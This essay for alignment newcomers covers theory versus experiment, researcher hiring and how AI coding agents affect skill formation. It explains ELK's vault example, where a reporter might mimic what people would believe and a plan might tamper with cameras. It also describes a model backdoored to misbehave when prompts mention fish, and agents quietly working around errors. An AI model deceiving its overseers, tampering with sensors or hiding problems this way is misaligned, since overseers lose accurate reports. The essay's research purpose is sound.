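*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets this out as a game between a builder and a breaker. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest-rated video. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can look as good as one that stops the thief. The predictor must contain some information about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted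 the picture, so the builder wants to add a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The first round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which people are sure of the answer, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in hard ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor and the people both reason with a network of linked facts, but not the same facts. The predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag".
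3. The builder says what the reporter should do in this case, which is to translate. It would check the points inside the vault and answer yes if one of them contains the diamond.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. It ignores what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, calculates what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
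5. The builder can try to show that this scenario is implausible, and in this round can't.

Both reporters answer every easy question correctly, so the training data don't favour the honest one. If people mislabelled a few examples, the data would favour the bad one, because the bad reporter would reproduce their mistakes. The breaker wins by showing that training could produce the bad reporter, and doesn't have to show that it would.

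In the next round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer answers wrongly and is penalized in training, which answers the first objection. But the breaker then imagines a reporter that copies a tireless observer who checks all 100. This reporter does well in training but still fails when the AI finds an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

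The builder then proposes that AI assistants should first improve people's understanding, and the breaker counters this too. None of the proposals in this sequence survived, but each failure shows what the next one has to handle. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

The breaker's failure stories can also be flawed. Christiano once told one about an AI that predicts the world by simulating physics in complete detail. The story was inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, and a computer can't run a fully detailed simulation of itself. This briefly saved the proposal, but the difficulty came back when he changed the story so that the AI used a less detailed model that was still alien to people.

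A newcomer can apply the vault example to her own experiment. Suppose she has trained a probe to detect false statements, using statements that people label correctly. A probe that detects what most people believe would score as well on these as one that detects what the model represents as true. So she should test it on popular misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, after checking that the model gets them right when asked. If the probe marks most of them as true, it has probably learned to detect popular belief. If it marks them as false, it may still have learned what well-informed people believe, which is the breaker's second move. She might never have thought of this test from the probe's accuracy alone.

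Other researchers have taken this problem from theory to real models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* introduces one such project and notes that the usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it in some form.

### How quickly theorists can find their mistakes

Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* describes theoretical work as much closer to experimental work than to sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives, which is how many people imagine it. The theorist builds intuition from examples, states a hypothesis and tries to break it, using thought experiments, calculations and simple cases in place of data. Xu, who co-wrote the vault example, would start to worry after about three days spent on a single step, such as designing an algorithm, without going back to test it against cases.

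One of his toy cases takes only a few minutes. Let *d* be true if the diamond is in the vault, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be true if someone has hacked the first or second camera. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

camera 1 = *d* or *h*₁

camera 2 = *d* or *h*₂

Someone might propose believing the diamond is there whenever both cameras show it. Combining the two lines gives *d* or (*h*₁ and *h*₂), so the rule fails when the diamond is gone and a thief has hacked both cameras. If each hack independently succeeds 10% of the time, the rule fails in 1% of thefts.

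Now suppose that a single hack, *h*, controls both cameras. Each then shows *d* or *h*. Swapping *d* and *h* changes nothing, so no method that relies only on these formulas can tell a diamond from a hack, however many cameras the owner installs. This is a small impossibility proof, and it shows that a plan relying on extra cameras must assume that no single hack controls them all. The real problem may still be solvable, and Xu treats such a result as a reason to ask what real vaults contain that the toy case leaves out.

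Mathematicians work in a similar way on a larger scale. In Terence Tao's account, which Xu quotes, people working on a major problem solve a simple case, find that their method depends on some special property, guess that the property always holds, and then discover counterexamples. After years of this, they have several methods that each work under known conditions, and they start to combine them. At each stage they learn from a proof or a counterexample whether they were right.

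A failure story gives less certain feedback than a counterexample in mathematics because someone has to judge whether it's plausible, and an objection can be available for a long time before anyone gives it enough weight. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he decides that a story is convincing enough to abandon an algorithm. Shah recalled that people had raised hard cases for one of Christiano's earlier proposals, such as translating between two languages with the help of people who each spoke only one of them, years before Christiano began looking for a different algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. He said he could probably always have told one about that proposal, but until the middle of 2017 he had thought the proposal might work without too many big changes.

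Xu accepts that theory is harder than experiment because it is difficult to get good feedback from the real world. His answer is to be as specific as possible, since a researcher often learns much more by working out the exact case in which an algorithm breaks than from a vague feeling that it is broken.

### Checked and unchecked ideas

These examples suggest that whether people check their ideas matters more than whether they work with arguments or models. A theorist who finds flaws in three of her own proposals in a week corrects more beliefs than someone who spends that week on a training run and accepts the result without question. Chan's definition of touching reality includes new theorems, and he found academics making the opposite mistake of believing results without asking whether they make sense. The well-read newcomers whom mentors complain about usually have no experimental results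 and haven't tried to find flaws in the arguments they repeat.

Building and breaking can show that training might produce a reporter that says what people want to hear. How often that happens depends on facts about neural networks that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. Experiments can measure the rate in today's models, but somebody has to think of the bad reporter first, and the rate may be different in more capable systems.

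Christiano doesn't treat theory as a substitute for experiments either, and in 2021 he wanted people to do both at the same time. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives his method at 25–50%, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a really good algorithm, he expected making it run in practice to take orders of magnitude more work.

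The critics are right that newcomers need something a string of quick experiments won't teach them, but they haven't shown that learning it requires years of study before the first experiment. A newcomer can spend an afternoon with two friends looking for flaws in a proposal, then use what they find to choose the next test. Before a project of more than a week or two, she could write down the threat it bears on, what each possible result would show, and the best objection she can think of. If she can't, she will probably benefit more from further thinking than from writing more code.

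### What employers want

MATS has twice asked employers which kinds of researcher they need. For the first study, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. Most organisations wanted Iterators. The safety teams of large AI companies had long lists of experiments that they needed people to run. Funders thought there were plenty of talented independent researchers, but wanted more proposals within a few existing directions and fewer speculative new ones. Growing organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised Amplifiers, MATS's name for people who understand the research and are especially good at managing and communicating.

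Few organisations were looking for Connectors, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's vision and didn't need a second. In the comments, one of the study's authors recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, which would make Connectors about 2–3% of the people they wanted. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

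Because demand was low and many aspiring Connectors seemed to be applying to MATS and similar programmes, yams and colleagues inferred that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. They didn't publish a count of either group. They report the consensus they drew from the interviews, so readers can't tell how many people held each view.

Asking existing organisations what talent they need may also understate how useful Connectors are. One commenter compared it to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A good Connector may start an organisation that doesn't exist yet, and yams and colleagues deliberately said little about the talent needed for that. And if Wentworth is right that the field has drifted towards easy problems, its employers will ask for more people to work on those problems.

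According to the interviewees, Connectors need to know the literature well, but reading and running experiments aren't enough. They develop mainly through regular debate with a variety of people who know the field, most of whom have little time. This can take years, with little to show along the way. Most interviewees thought that judging who has the ability took extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. MATS concluded that it should treat its programme as a residency for Connectors and avoid judging them too much on short-term results. It had also found that fellows got less out of a compulsory reading curriculum than out of a similar optional list.

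A newcomer in 2024 could not count on anyone hiring her for her ideas. She had a better chance if she ran experiments within an established line of research and kept up her conceptual work by arguing with colleagues. Someone who read and theorised alone would have lacked both the experiments employers wanted and the debate Connectors need.

The second study, based on 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted in the last quarter of 2025, found that technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill they had trouble finding. The report also recommends that researchers learn which threat models are plausible, which research agendas address them and what each agenda assumes, all of which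 is conceptual preparation.

The evidence for the forecast is limited. MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, with no quantitative analysis. MATS chose the organisations, and one person did all the interviews and wrote the report. Interviewees' predictions about future needs had differed in 2024. Teichman said that nobody had formally checked how well the first report held up. The two reports also define Connectors somewhat differently. The first describes people who link theory to experiments, while the second describes people who create entirely new research paradigms, which very few researchers of any age have done.

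Even if the forecast is right, employers probably won't start hiring people who have only read and argued. Organisations told MATS that they have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they look for researchers who can already work with little help. Teichman added that the large AI companies wanted something like a combined Connector and Iterator, or at least an Iterator with extremely good research taste. A newcomer who expects to look for a job in two years therefore has a reason to practise finding flaws in proposals now, but little reason to stop running experiments.

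## What newcomers learn when AI agents run the experiments

AI coding agents, which write, run and debug code with little human help, can now do much of the experimental work that mentors tell newcomers to start with. A newcomer can describe an experiment to an agent in a paragraph and have a graph an hour later, but she may learn much less than someone who spent two days getting the same result.

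What a newcomer learns depends on which parts of the work she hands over to an AI agent. She can have it write the code, run it and fix whatever breaks, and still choose the question, check that the code really tests it, and work out what the result shows herself. The newcomer who tested whether a model abandons correct answers let an AI system write her script, but she chose the question, wrote down a prediction, read 20 of the changed replies and thought of a control. An agent could have done all of that too. If she had only asked it whether language models are sycophantic, and it had reported a 12-point drop with a tidy explanation, she would have practised very little.

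For a learner, though, the two kinds of work overlap. When she finds out that a script records the first letter in each reply, she is debugging, but she also learns to distrust automatic scoring.

### How much agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. Of the tasks agents received that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that they completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

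OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better, which a newcomer hasn't learned to do yet. But her tasks are usually much easier than OpenAI's, since a first project may need only a few hundred prompts and some standard tools. If her agent succeeds at 90% of such tasks and the failures are independent, it will finish a four-task project unaided about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In the remaining third, she has to notice that something went wrong and find out what.

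She will also have a much smaller budget. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. BlueDot's rapid grants average $650, which would cover about a quarter of a day of the median researcher's use.

OpenAI's researchers still do most of the judging. In interviews, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". An earlier OpenAI analysis sorted the agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained rare. These findings describe what researchers chose to delegate, which may be less than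 the agents could have done.

This division of labour may not last. The interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as The Rundown AI also reports. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. (The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.)

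### Choosing the next experiment

*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, a forum post from July 2026, tested one part of judgement that newcomers also need, which is choosing the further experiments that would convince a sceptic of a first finding. The study hid every experiment except the main one in each of four recent safety papers and asked seven models to predict the missing ones, allowing up to 64 proposals at a time. Each proposal had to state what the researchers would change, what they would measure and what a result would establish. Another AI system counted a proposal as a match only if it changed the same thing as a hidden experiment, but the proposal didn't have to predict the right result.

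With 64 proposals each, the models together found all 8 hidden experiments in one paper, 10 of 12 in another, 7 of 9 in a third and only 2 of 7 in the last. Results varied more between papers than between models, and bigger models didn't reliably do better.

In the paper that the tested models failed on, researchers had trained another model on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. That model behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. None of the tested models proposed any of the five experiments on inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples under an instruction to behave badly, hoping that it will behave well without the instruction. When three of the tested models were shown one of the five, they found a closely related experiment in about a quarter of runs.

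But many of the models' other proposals were sensible. One was to test whether someone who hadn't seen the training data could discover the finished model's trigger. The paper didn't include that experiment, so the proposal scored nothing. The study therefore measures how well models predict what particular researchers did, not how good the models' ideas are. It also covered only four papers. A commenter who was building a similar test worried about the small samples and suspected that the models would have done better with different prompts. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and on at least one well-defined alignment task with an automatic score, agents have found a method that beat experienced researchers' ideas.

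An agent can give a newcomer 64 follow-up experiments, but in this study even the best model matched fewer than nine hidden ones with that many. She has to decide which few are worth running, and even experienced safety researchers sometimes disagree about such choices. The list may also omit the most interesting experiment, particularly if it depends on connecting the finding with a different line of research.

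### The case for letting the agent write the code

BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers with 30 hours for a project to let AI write all the code. Vibe-coding means describing what a program should do and having a model write it. BlueDot argues that nobody can learn both engineering and research in that time, so newcomers should pick one, and that a research sprint should build research taste. People develop taste by repeatedly choosing an experiment, forming a hypothesis and revising their intuitions when the result surprises them. Letting AI write the code also gives newcomers more time to write up the project, which is what gets them their next opportunity.

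AI agents can give a newcomer more practice at judging experiments, as long as she still does the judging herself. Suppose an experiment takes her ten hours, eight on code and two on thinking about the question and the result. In 30 hours she finishes three experiments and gets six hours of practice at judging. If an agent cuts the eight hours to one, she finishes ten experiments and gets 20 hours of practice. If she hands over the thinking as well, she could finish 30 experiments but would get no practice at judging.

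Agents also weaken one of the main excuses for putting off experiments. Chan blamed aversion to tedious work more than anything else, and agents can now do much of that work. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an established researcher who studies how to break models into simpler parts estimates that another 6 to 12 months of better tools could make this research three to five times as fast as it was a year earlier, even if the models themselves stopped improving. The team had spent most of its time running sweeps on toy models, looking at the figures and thinking about what might be wrong. The estimate is one person's guess about one research direction, but that routine is common in empirical work.

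So a well-read newcomer with access to an agent has little reason to spend another month preparing for a first test, but she may still not run one. Nanda put off even short experiments, and an agent doesn't help someone who is afraid of finding out that her idea is wrong.

Agents can also hide useful information. If an agent had quietly worked around Chan's trouble with TensorFlow, he would have missed an early sign that his idea was wrong.

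BlueDot accepts that newcomers need to know whether the code does what they intended. It suggests that they ask the model that wrote the code for a summary, then question it until they feel confident. This should catch some misunderstandings, but people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, and a model that misread the request may describe its code just as wrongly. Questions about the code also miss flaws elsewhere in the experiment. The code for the probe that detected the word "not" could have been perfect, because the mistake was in the false statements.

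### The case that judgement is worth more

Others draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same change. If anyone can get an experiment run, what matters is knowing which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. That seems to favour conceptual preparation, and perhaps the people who have spent a year reading.

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS agreed with at least the first part. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to put more weight on research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. That fits their forecast about Connectors. Interviewees said senior engineers got far more out of agents than juniors did. Seniors could spot and correct an agent's bad designs, while juniors often accepted the output uncritically and built "spaghetti code" that somebody later had to rewrite.

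Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes similar behaviour among job applicants. A surprising number had the model start writing code before they had thought about an approach. Candidates also skimmed large changes and said they looked good when they couldn't realistically have reviewed them.

Both accounts rest on employers' impressions, and neither concerns people who had prepared by reading about alignment. If they are right, judgement is valuable, but they don't show that reading produces it. The senior engineers presumably learned to recognise bad code by writing some themselves and dealing with the problems it caused.

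Conceptual preparation helps with a kind of checking that engineering experience doesn't cover. An agent could flawlessly run the 500 programming tasks meant to reveal planted security holes, but the newcomer would still have to work out which threat the tasks test for. She also needs to spot a broken scoring script, which she is more likely to do if she has broken a few herself. If an agent does the routine work, she may miss the practice that taught senior people how to supervise agents.

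### A trial of AI help and skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on this worry. It is a randomised trial of 52 people who programmed regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI chat assistant that would write the full solution if asked. The other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

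People with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person with the assistant did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster either, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

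The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median participant in the group without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the group with AI. Shen and Tamkin think resolving errors independently helped the group without AI learn. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out that people will need to catch errors to oversee AI in high-stakes settings. A newcomer needs the same skill to check an agent's experiment.

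Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant and found six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
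| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

BlueDot's advice to question the model about its code could lead to either the best or the worst score in this table. A newcomer who asks why the code excludes certain replies may learn how the experiment works. If she instead keeps asking "Is this right?" and pastes in the corrections, she resembles the group that scored 24% and took the longest.

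These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so people who already understood more may have asked better questions. Only the overall comparison between participants with and without the assistant was randomized.

It is also uncertain how well the trial's results apply to alignment newcomers. BlueDot could fairly reply that its participants aren't trying to learn a Python library, so it doesn't matter if they fail a quiz on one. The trial lasted about an hour and didn't measure whether anyone could choose a good experiment or interpret a result. It also used GPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents require even less human participation. That seems likely for knowledge of the code, but newcomers might still gain research judgement overall if they spend the time an agent saves on choosing experiments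 and interpreting results.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, finds that AI reliably improves people's performance while they use it, but its effects on what they can do without it range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. The review calls this explanation strong and consistent but not yet established, because no study had randomly assigned who did the thinking.

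*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It searched their practice records for a pattern that it links to AI use. Users who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly, except those connected with two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to support their practice while others use it to replace practice. But the users chose how to practise, so the difference could have other causes.

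### Ways to keep practising judgement

A newcomer can let an agent write the code and still do most of the thinking. The simplest way is to write down a prediction before the agent runs anything. She can then read 20 raw outputs before the agent's summary, because the summary will influence what she notices.

She should also try to explain the experiment without the agent's help. If she can't say how the agent chose the questions or what counts as a changed answer, she isn't ready to interpret the result. When something breaks, she could spend ten minutes looking for the cause before asking the agent to fix it. This is slower, so it makes most sense for faults that affect what the experiment measures, not for errors like a missing bracket, which will teach her little about models.

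In another exercise, she has a second agent secretly make a mistake in the analysis half of the time, such as scoring some wrong answers as right, and then she tries to tell which versions are faulty. She gets clear feedback within the hour, which real research seldom offers. But the planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, and she won't learn to spot a kind of mistake that neither she nor the agent has thought of.

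Some other habits look less useful. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who retyped the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it. A rule against using AI at all may be hard to keep. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. They were crowd workers on flat pay, so a motivated newcomer might do better, but she will also be working unsupervised.

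None of these studies tested whether predicting results first or reading raw outputs preserves research judgement when an agent does the rest. Language models improved after training on outcomes, which makes prediction look promising, but this is indirect evidence about people. A training programme could test both habits cheaply by giving every participant the same agent and randomly asking half of them to make a prediction and read 20 outputs before seeing each summary. At the end, everyone would review an unfamiliar experiment with a hidden flaw. With about 64 people in each group, the programme would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. BlueDot could probably find enough volunteers on its courses.
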